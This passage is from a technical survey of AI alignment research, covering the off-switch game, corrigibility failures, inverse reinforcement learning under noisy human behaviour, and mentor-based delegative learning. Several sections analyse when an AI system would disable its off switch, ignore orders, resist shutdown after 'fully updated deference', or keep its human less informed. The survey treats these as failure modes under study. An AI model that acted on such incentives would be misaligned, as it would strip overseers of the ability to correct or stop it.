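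That reassuring result depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose a plant robot's model covers output and energy use but not the smell of leaking gas. An operator notices the smell and orders a step that lowers output and uses more energy. No positive weights on the two features could make that step the best one, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it. In the paper's simulations, with 10 actions and normally 10 features, robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually still reached the maximum autonomy advantage.

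More data does not make up for a missing feature. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restates the result as persistent misalignment, meaning that the robot takes suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. If one of those actions can be fatal, the problem is the same as with a fixed human error rate over an unlimited horizon, except that the robot makes the errors.

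The paper on obedience suggests a check for robots that use maximum likelihood, a method that picks the weights under which the observed orders were most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of the weights, such a robot obeys the first order it receives as long as some set of weights would make that order best. So the robot can obey unconditionally for a trial period, ten rounds in the simulation, and calculate for each order whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it would have disobeyed too often, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this check improved robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that the robot chooses the same actions even if it has misjudged how noisy the human is, which is not true of the theoretically optimal robot.

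The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now. That is sensible advice for its setting, where rounds are independent and a bad order loses one round's reward. The setting has no irreversible actions, so the results don't show how obedient a robot should be to an operator who might one day give it a fatal order.

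### A robot with nothing left to learn

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the off-switch game, the robot is corrigible because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that this reason disappears once the robot has learned everything it can. They call this the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game.

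According to the objection, the game leaves out an option. The robot can refuse to be shut down, gather all the information it can about human preferences, and then act on its final estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can learn about the objective elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

Human error makes it more attractive for the robot to disable its off switch and investigate for itself. Suppose the robot could find out whether its action is good by investigating, which would reduce its utility by c. Deferring to a perfect human is worth G and investigating is worth G − c, so the robot would rather defer. With the 10 per cent chance of harm from the first row of the table, G is 9, but deferring to a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 8.3. The robot would then rather disable the switch and investigate if c is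 less than 0.7.

This might do little damage if the robot's final estimate were correct, but Yudkowsky expects it to be wrong. In the article's example, a system has somehow concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it learns that they like red and carries on with red paperclips.

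Russell replies that a system could reach that conclusion only if its designers had given the truth a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. Until the system is certain, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He says that if the prior excludes the exact truth but includes something 0.1 per cent different, people will still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answers that a system stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The system can also foresee this, he argues, and protect itself in the meantime. He thinks any rule for inferring human values that people can currently write down would end up so far from the truth that acting on it would destroy everything of value.

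Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a small error in the system's idea of human values causes a proportionate loss or a total one. Russell measures his 0.1 per cent error by its effect on the outcome, so the loss is small by definition. But a small error in the rule for inferring values could still have a large effect on the outcome. Hadfield-Menell's thesis lends Yudkowsky some support, because it gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. Russell has a good answer to the paperclip example as stated, but it depends on a prior that includes the truth, which is a strong requirement when nobody knows how to write human values down.

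Even a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly can have a reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot may be missing a fact about the world that she knows, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The robot has this reason to defer only while she knows something it doesn't.

Other researchers have found more ways for the incentive to fail. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programming error in the robot's model of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that the same can happen after small changes to three other assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that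 her feedback is free. If feedback isn't free, the robot may not ask for it even from a perfect human. For the robot that sees a 1 per cent chance of harm, her advice is worth at most 0.5, so it will not ask if it would lose more than that by asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

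Freedman and Gleave reply to Carey that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. They also suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a system that defers most of the time may still avoid the worst outcomes. But the example of the two supervisors shows that the remaining deference can go to the wrong person. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small, verified module works correctly.

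In a related approach, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives its agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority, rather than deriving deference from uncertainty. The objectives about shutdown and catastrophic actions rank above the task, so no gain on the task can justify bypassing the switch. This removes the threshold H/(G + H), but it also removes the robot's reason to ignore the toddler, so the designers have to decide in advance who may use the switch.

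### When the human and the robot see different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human whose payoff the AI shares. It finds that the AI sometimes does better by not deferring.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has code that is either legacy or modern, also with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

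| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth +2. The overall expected payoff is 1. The AI can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. The user gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4, the best the two can achieve.

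The user reasons perfectly in both arrangements. But when the AI always asks, she makes the wrong choice in two of the four equally likely situations: she refuses legacy code that would have worked on 1.0 and allows legacy code that fails on 2.0. Missing information looks much like human error to an AI that can see the code, and it weakens the case for deferring in the same way.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI has observed, and that never deferring is optimal if the AI already knows everything relevant that the human has observed. Between these extremes, the AI can defer less when the human knows more. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks before running code when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole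 number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes her answers about the other type more useful, but she can't tell which type a question concerns unless the AI stops asking about the first.

If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. A channel that carries only a few messages may not help, and in some games adding a single message takes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice, and its model assumes one round and free feedback. In this model, more information or communication never lowers the payoff that two perfectly coordinated players can reach. But if the human ignores what she could infer from being asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an AI that maximises it may have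 an incentive to keep her less informed.

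## Learning what people want from behaviour that contains mistakes

In the off-switch game and the study of obedience, robots learned about a person's goals from the press of a switch or a series of orders. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn goals from behaviour in general, by finding a reward function that would explain an observed policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their two reasons for studying it. An answer might help explain how people and animals learn, and engineers could use the inferred reward to train an agent for the same task. Unlike an agent that only imitates the person, one that knows the goal can also pursue it in a new setting or more skilfully than the person did.

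At the chemical plant, a learning algorithm would infer from the operator's logs how much the operator cares about output, energy use and not destroying the plant. But the logs also record the operator's mistakes, which the algorithm needs some way to distinguish from preferences.

### Noisy rationality

To do this, the algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. The simplest model is that people always act optimally. Under this model, if the operator opens the fatal valve even once, the algorithm must infer that opening it was at least as good as leaving it shut.

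Most researchers instead assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β determines how strongly value influences choice. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. When β is 1 and there are two actions, the person takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time if it is worse by one unit, and 0.7 per cent of the time if it is worse by five. The noisy human in the off-switch game followed the two-action version of this formula, but with β defined the opposite way,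 so that a larger β meant more noise.

### What the logs show about the cost of an explosion

Suppose engineers fit this model, with β set to 1, to the logs of an operator who opens the fatal valve once in 1,000 decisions. The odds of leaving the valve shut are 999 to 1. In the model, these odds equal exp(L), where L is the loss from opening the valve, so the algorithm infers a loss of ln 999, or about 6.9 units.

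The model infers a loss of 6.9 whether the true loss is 10 or 10,000. A noisily rational operator would open the valve about once in 22,000 decisions if the loss were 10, and practically never if it were 10,000. The real operator opens it more often because he sometimes goes to the wrong reactor, but the model attributes those errors to him caring less about the loss.

In general, an error rate of ε caps the inferred loss at ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β. With β at 1, the cap is 13.8 for an operator who errs once in a million decisions and 20.7 for one who errs once in a billion. If the operator also sets the wrong temperature once in 20 decisions, the algorithm infers a loss of ln 19, or 2.9, for that mistake. It therefore infers that destroying the plant is 2.3 times as bad as setting the wrong temperature. Choosing another β does not change this ratio, because it rescales every loss equally.

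Suppose a system with this inferred reward considers a new schedule that gains 0.1 units per batch and adds a 1 per cent chance of an explosion. It estimates the expected loss from the added risk at 0.069 units, so it adopts the schedule. If the true loss from an explosion is 10,000 units, the expected loss is 100 units per batch.

More logs from the same operator only make the algorithm more confident that the loss is 6.9. Logs from a perfect operator would not correct the estimate either. If the algorithm uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of an error after n decisions without one, it infers a loss of ln(n + 1), which is again 6.9 after 1,000 decisions. It would need about e^10,000 decisions without an error to infer a loss of 10,000.

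The engineers could instead assume that the operator always knows the best action but takes a random one with some small probability. This is a much better description of an operator who goes to the wrong reactor. But under this assumption the error rate doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a loss of 1 fits the logs as well as a loss of 10,000.

Assuming noisy rationality can still give correct results when the person departs from that model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which departures are harmless when the algorithm has unlimited data. If the person's most likely action is always a best one, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Our operator leaves the valve shut 999 times in 1,000, so the algorithm correctly infers that the valve should stay shut. However, this guarantee holds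 only in the environment where the person was acting, and the new schedule changes that environment.

To get the trade-offs right as well, the inferred reward has to rank all policies in the correct order, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming noisy rationality achieves this only if the person is noisily rational, though the assumed β can differ from the person's. Someone who is careful about temperatures but absent-minded about valves is not noisily rational in this sense. The model of perfect optimality tolerates no departures from its assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about experts in general. A wrong noise level only rescales the reward, but if the expert is mistaken about the goal, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

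### Two operators who behave identically

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can never learn a person's goals and irrationality together from behaviour alone, without assuming a particular model.

One way to describe a person is as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Consider an operator who wants the plant to run and accidentally opens the valve once in 1,000 decisions. Another operator wants to destroy the plant but is so inept that he leaves the valve shut 999 times in 1,000. If their planners are exact opposites, as their goals are, the two operators behave identically in every possible situation, so watching them for longer, or in other plants, will not tell them apart.

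Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour. The person may have no goals and simply behave this way. They may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do. Or they may want to avoid what they do, and always choose the worst action by their own standards.

Scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A full explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three extreme explanations adds only a few lines to that program. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite also takes only a few lines, which reverse the signs of the goal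 and the planner.

The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it must also state which actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete explanation would have to say why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the accepted explanation is longer. The rest of their argument depends on using a programming language in which the few extra lines are short, as they are in ordinary languages. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what people want.

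People nevertheless infer one another's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could have learned from observation alone. Noisy rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. A weaker one is that a person's most common choice is one of the best available. This rules out the inept saboteur and is enough to identify the best policies in a familiar environment, by Skalse and Abate's theorem. But it doesn't determine whether an explosion counts as a loss of 10 units or 10,000.

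Another approach is to examine how the person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Two explanations fit her call: she may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. If she were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and nobody has comparable labels for the parts of a human brain.

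Even a correct explanation of an operator's behaviour can be dangerous, because a system that has no uncertainty about what the operator wants has an incentive to override the operator's mistakes, as in the off-switch game. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not capture the value of a person's mental integrity or self-determination.

### When a slightly wrong model does little harm

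No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about people's goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that it may not, but does under certain conditions.

Their negative result applies when actions are continuous. In their example, a person chooses a position on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high positions are better. The algorithm assumes the person is noisily rational. This is correct except that, when θ is close to 0, the person hugely overrates a tiny range of positions around 1. The range is so narrow that this mistake hardly affects their behaviour overall. But if the algorithm sees only one action and it falls in this range, the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1 when θ is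 close to 0.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observed actions, a quirk in a person's behaviour can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value, however close the behaviour must stay to the model. They doubt that this would happen in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the algorithm observed. The person would also rarely choose an action in the narrow range the quirk affects, so most records of their behaviour would not mislead the algorithm.

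For the positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. They also assume strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of those parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Informally, if making a flavour of ice cream more rewarding has led someone to prefer it, making it more rewarding still must not change their mind. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

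(2/c) × the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a better model of the human gives a better guarantee. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on c. When an operator chooses between leaving the valve shut and opening it, noisy rationality satisfies the condition, but c is roughly the probability that a noisily rational operator would open the valve at the largest loss under consideration. If that loss is 10, c is about 0.000045. If the true loss is also 10 and the operator errs once in 1,000 decisions, the divergence from the model is only 0.002, but the bound allows a squared error of 94, when the actual squared error is about 9.6. If the loss may be as high as 10,000, c is about e^−10,000 and the bound rules out nothing. The guarantee is weakest for disasters because a noisily rational person behaves almost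 the same way whether a disaster is bad or much worse.

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion with simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too little about the future, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed the players were near-optimal inferred the wrong location for the pad. As Hong and colleagues made the algorithm's model of the players more accurate, its estimates improved steadily, with no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

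This is good evidence about frequent, visible mistakes. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the players crashed often enough for an imitator to learn how they crashed. The experiment didn't include a mistake that happens once in 1,000 games and is a thousand times as harmful as the others.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors, because a reward function and its exact opposite can have almost the same parameters if all rewards are tiny. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores scale and is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that a small change in behaviour causes only a small error if and only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different behaviour.

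No continuous behavioural model, including noisy rationality, meets this condition if every reward function is possible. Suppose one operator values setting A by 0.004 units more than setting B, and another values B by 0.004 units more than A. With β at 1, they choose A 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time respectively, so their behaviour is almost identical even though their preferences are opposite. Confusing them would probably do little harm when the difference in value is this small. But an operator who chooses almost at random, with β at 0.001, would behave in exactly the same way if the difference were four units.

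Mistakes about how people discount the future can be even worse. Suppose the operator's discount factor is 0.99 but the algorithm assumes 0.98. The algorithm could add to its reward function a bonus of 9,800 for reaching some state and a penalty of 10,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth 9,800 when the operator reaches the state, so the two cancel and the algorithm cannot use the logs to rule them out. With the true factor, the penalty is worth 9,900, so each visit has a net value of −100. If that state is normal operation, a system using this reward function will avoid running the plant.

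In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. They now prove that for most natural behavioural models, any error in the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

Hong and colleagues show that the change in a person's behaviour is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. In the example above, with two actions and rewards of at most 1, their bound on the divergence is 200, which is far too large to be useful. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' guarantee weakens in proportion to the error, while the other paper considers the worst case over all reward functions, but neither gives a useful guarantee for the operator's valve.

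Restricting the possible reward functions can restore continuity. An algorithm limited to small, simple rewards, for instance, cannot add the bonus of 9,800. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and a limit on large rewards might exclude the true penalty for an explosion.

There is little reason to think human data meet these conditions. Skalse and Abate point out that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Hong and colleagues did not check directly whether the Lunar Lander players satisfied log-concavity. They give a simple navigation problem in which a natural policy violates it, and warn that relying on their bound when the condition fails could produce a disastrously wrong reward without the user knowing.

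### A human who is still learning

People often make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. A bandit is a set of options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward when pulled. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. The human then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

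If the human already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. But the same strategy can fail permanently with a human who is still learning. If a good arm happens to give low rewards at first, the human stops suggesting it, the robot stops pulling it, and neither finds out that it was better.

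A human who does worse alone can be easier for a robot to help. Suppose every arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the robot sees the human's suggestions but not the rewards. A player who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. When the player acts alone, regret grows linearly, because even the best arm sometimes gives a 0 and the player then leaves it. But each suggestion reveals exactly what the last reward was, so the robot can play as well as the best possible player. A more skilful player would often stay with a good arm after a 0, and the robot could not tell that the reward was 0.

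Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms. With a robot's help, the win-stay, lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player. These results depend on the robot knowing how the human learns. When the robot instead assumed that the win-stay, lose-shift player already knew the best arm, that player's regret doubled. For four of the five kinds of learner, help based on that assumption was worse than no help.

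The simulated players were simple programs, and no arm did lasting damage. If one arm destroyed the plant, the player could reveal this only after somebody had pulled it. Chan and colleagues also prove that a robot can help a wider class of learners eventually find the best arm, but this robot ensures that every arm is pulled infinitely often. A fatal arm would therefore be pulled too, which is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell.

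Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, extend the question to environments whose state changes. If they assume only that the human's average regret shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which actions are best by predicting that the human's latest choice in each situation was right, but cannot reliably learn how much better those actions are. If the human instead becomes noisily rational over time, with a known β, the observer can also learn how much better they are by counting how often the human takes each action. These estimates depend on the formula for noisy rationality, so an operator who keeps opening the valve by mistake would still produce a figure of 6.9.

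### Better models of mistakes

Mistakes can help an algorithm infer what people want if it correctly models what causes them. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some kinds of irrationality make rewards easier to infer, and that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harms the inference much more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a shortsighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are similar.

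The difficulty is finding out which mistakes people make. In 2019, Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument may explain why. Researchers have since focused on narrower questions about mistakes.

It can be hard to tell whether an apparent mistake really was one. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a doctor's decision may look bad only because the medical record leaves out something the doctor saw. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If we applied such a method to the accident at Illiopolis, we might find that the operator's actions would have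 made sense at the reactor next door, which is a much better explanation than that the operator didn't care about causing an explosion. But the method could equally make a real error of judgement look optimal by adding an observation that nobody made.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with lapses of attention. The robot asks the person for new demonstrations focused on features they may have neglected, and assumes that their goals have not changed but that their rationality parameters for those features have. In the valve example, the result would depend heavily on the assumed parameters. An algorithm given one opening in 1,000 decisions will infer a loss of 10,000 only if the engineers set β for that decision to about 0.0007, and they would have no reason to choose that number unless they already knew the loss.

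*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a formula for mistakes with limits, set in advance, on how far each of several demonstrators may be from optimal. The method looks for all the reward functions consistent with those limits. Suppose engineers assume that the plant operator loses at most 0.1 units per decision, on average, by opening the valve. If the operator makes this mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the inferred loss from an explosion is at most 100 units. The inferred loss is still limited, but by an explicit assumption that someone can dispute. If the true loss is 10,000 units, the operator loses an average of 10 units per decision, and the engineers' assumption was wrong.

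Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of information. At the plant, engineers could infer the trade-off between output and energy use from the logs and set the penalty for an explosion themselves. The operator's mistakes would then not affect that penalty. The system would still need an accurate estimate of how likely an explosion is, which Borden Chemical's analysts misjudged in 1999.

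## Mentors who avoid disaster but seldom act best

Even if engineers set the penalty for an explosion, the system still has to find out which actions cause one. It can't safely do that by experiment, but it can ask an operator who already knows. Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how good such a mentor has to be. In 2017 she began by requiring that the mentor's most likely action always be the best one. By the end of that year she had a theorem about a mentor who, left alone, would almost certainly fail to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the relaxed requirements on the mentor weakened the theorem in some other way.

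The basic setup is the same throughout. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent sees what the mentor did and what happened next. The mentor's action has its full effect, so a mentor who opens the fatal valve destroys the plant, just as the agent would.

### A mentor who is careful when it matters

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a number β to measure how reliable the mentor is. The agent never sees the reward. If an action loses a share L of the achievable value, the mentor may take it at most e^(−βL) times as often as their most likely action. The most likely action therefore loses no value. This assumption is close to noisy rationality.

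The agent effectively looks ahead t = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The theorem assumes that β grows faster than t^(2/3) and that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The share of value the agent loses then shrinks to zero as t grows. The environment can be almost anything, and the list of hypotheses can be infinite.

Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. One is a trap that ends all reward forever, one earns nothing in the current round and one earns 1. The agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose t is a million and β is 100,000. The useless action loses only a millionth of the total value, so the mentor need only be e^0.1 times as likely to take the good action as the useless one. It may therefore choose correctly as little as 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But the probability that it takes the trap can be at most about e^−100,000, which is practically zero.

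This mentor earns about 0.525 per round on its own. The agent can delegate for the first 10,000 rounds, count the mentor's choices and then repeat the most frequent one forever. The chance that the useless action is the most frequent is about one in three million, and delegating for those rounds loses about half a per cent of the total value. The agent does far better than its mentor because it can average out the mentor's noise.

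In less simple environments, the agent delegates whenever it expects every available action to lose more than 1/(βt^(1/3)) of the total value. In the example, this threshold is a tenth of one round's reward. Over t rounds, the agent's own actions can then lose up to about t^(2/3)/β. It delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds and can lose about 1/β each time, which comes to the same amount. A lower threshold would make its own actions safer but would also make it delegate more often. Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

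A reader objected that a mentor who gives every action some probability must eventually fall into the trap. Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed mentor, but that hers becomes more careful as the horizon grows, fast enough that the total risk approaches zero. The plant operator's caution doesn't grow with the horizon. If the operator opens the valve once in a million decisions, β is at most about 14, which is enough for a horizon of about 50 rounds, ignoring constants.

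### A mentor who is merely sane

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) dropped the requirement that the mentor usually be right. In every state, a sane mentor must never take an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run, and must take a best or nearly best action with probability greater than some ε. An operator who finds the right temperature once in 50 attempts, but would never open the valve, is sane for ε = 0.01.

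This operator's most common choice may be a bad one, so the agent can no longer tell which actions are good by counting the operator's choices. It has to see the reward, which it didn't need before. The environment also has to be a finite Markov decision process, which means it has a finite number of states and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper works as follows.

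1. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves in every state.
2. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If even one of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking this action in this state, the agent delegates.
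4. It updates its beliefs on what happened and, if it delegated, on what the mentor did.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check works because a sane mentor never takes a fatal action, so anything the mentor might do is safe. Suppose the agent must open one of two valves and has two hypotheses about which is fatal. Whichever valve it wants to open, one hypothesis implies that the mentor would never touch it, so the agent delegates. The mentor opens the safe valve, and the agent rules out the false hypothesis and never has to ask about these valves again. The agent doesn't always need to see the mentor act in the same state, because a hypothesis can link what the mentor does at one reactor to what the mentor would do at another.

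Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise it might keep asking about possibilities it had nearly ruled out. The probability of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), and if the agent does discard it, the guarantee no longer covers the plant.

Whenever the agent delegates, its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so on average it learns something by watching. It has only a limited amount to learn, because there are only N hypotheses. As long as it keeps the true one, the expected number of delegations is at most

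ln N / (η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))),

which is about 2.7 × ln N/(ηε) when ε is small. With ten hypotheses, η at 0.001 and ε at 0.01, the agent delegates at most about 620,000 times on average, and discards the truth with a probability of at most 0.9 per cent. Raising η to 0.01 divides the number of delegations by ten but raises that probability to 9 per cent.

The main theorem bounds the share of value lost by

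C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) / t]^(1/4),

where C is an unspecified constant, A is the number of actions and τ is roughly how many rounds' reward a nonfatal mistake can cost. As the horizon grows, this share shrinks to zero, so the agent approaches the best possible policy. But it does so slowly, because halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε at 0.1, and both τ and C at 1, the bound guarantees 90 per cent of the achievable value only once the horizon reaches about 700 billion rounds. At one decision per second, that is 22,000 years.

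A real agent could do much better than this, as the agent with two valves did. The theorem is more useful as a proof that a sane mentor is enough than as a prediction of how fast any system would learn. Engineers also have to choose the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

### How the agent overtakes its mentor

An agent could satisfy the safety condition by delegating in every round, but it would never do better than the mentor. Suppose the plant has ten harmless temperature settings, of which one earns 1 per round and the others earn 0.5. An operator who picks settings at random is sane, because none of them is fatal and the operator picks the best one a tenth of the time. This operator averages 0.55 per round, and so does an agent that always delegates.

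Kosoy's agent tries the settings the mentor might choose, sees how much reward each one earns and settles on the best. It learns only which actions are safe from the mentor, and uses the reward to work out which of those are worth taking. The mentor can therefore be bad at almost everything, as long as the reward is accurate and the mentor never makes a big mistake.

### How far apart the probabilities must lie

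The plant operator does occasionally make a big mistake. Michael Cohen, whose theorem on thorough explorers appeared in the first section, raised a similar case with Kosoy online. He asked whether there is any limit on how likely the agent is to fall into a trap if the mentor falls into it with a probability of one in a billion.

Kosoy confirmed that there is none, because the 2019 paper assumes a probability of exactly zero. The algorithm checks only whether the mentor might take an action, so even a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses wrongly implies that opening the valve is harmless and profitable. If every hypothesis gives the operator at least a tiny chance of opening the valve, the agent will open it when it draws the wrong hypothesis.

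Kosoy added that she could easily extend the theorem to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with a probability δ much smaller than ε. One way would be to change the check. If the operator opens the valve once in a million decisions and takes the best action at least once in a hundred, the agent could treat an action as safe only if it is confident that the operator takes it more than once in 10,000 decisions.

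Even so, the operator could cause a disaster each time the agent delegates. If the agent delegates 620,000 times, as the bound in the earlier example permits, an operator with an error rate of one in a million has about a 46 per cent chance of destroying the plant while answering. So δ may need to be small compared with one over the number of times the agent will delegate, as well as much smaller than ε.

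Cohen, however, was mainly interested in the ratio of the agent's probability of acting unsafely to the mentor's when the programmers don't know any bounds on the mentor's error rates. Kosoy replied that her agent needs to know δ and ε to achieve the best bound. If these values are unknown, engineers can let the agent's assumed values change with the horizon so that they eventually become correct, but then nobody knows how long the horizon has to be.

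She had not worked out a ratio for sane mentors. For the earlier inverse setting, she estimated that the mentor's probability of acting unsafely is roughly e^(−β) per round, and the agent's is at most about t^(2/3)/β over the whole horizon. In the example with three actions, the mentor's probability is e^−100,000 per round and the agent's is up to 10 per cent in total. The agent's real risk may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't require it to be anywhere near as safe as its mentor.

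Kosoy attributed the difference to what she and Cohen were each trying to achieve. Cohen's agent only has to imitate its mentor well, so it can be compared with the mentor whatever the mentor's quality. Kosoy's agent has to approach the best possible policy, which the mentor may never do, so it needs stronger assumptions.

### Unreachable states and endless ones

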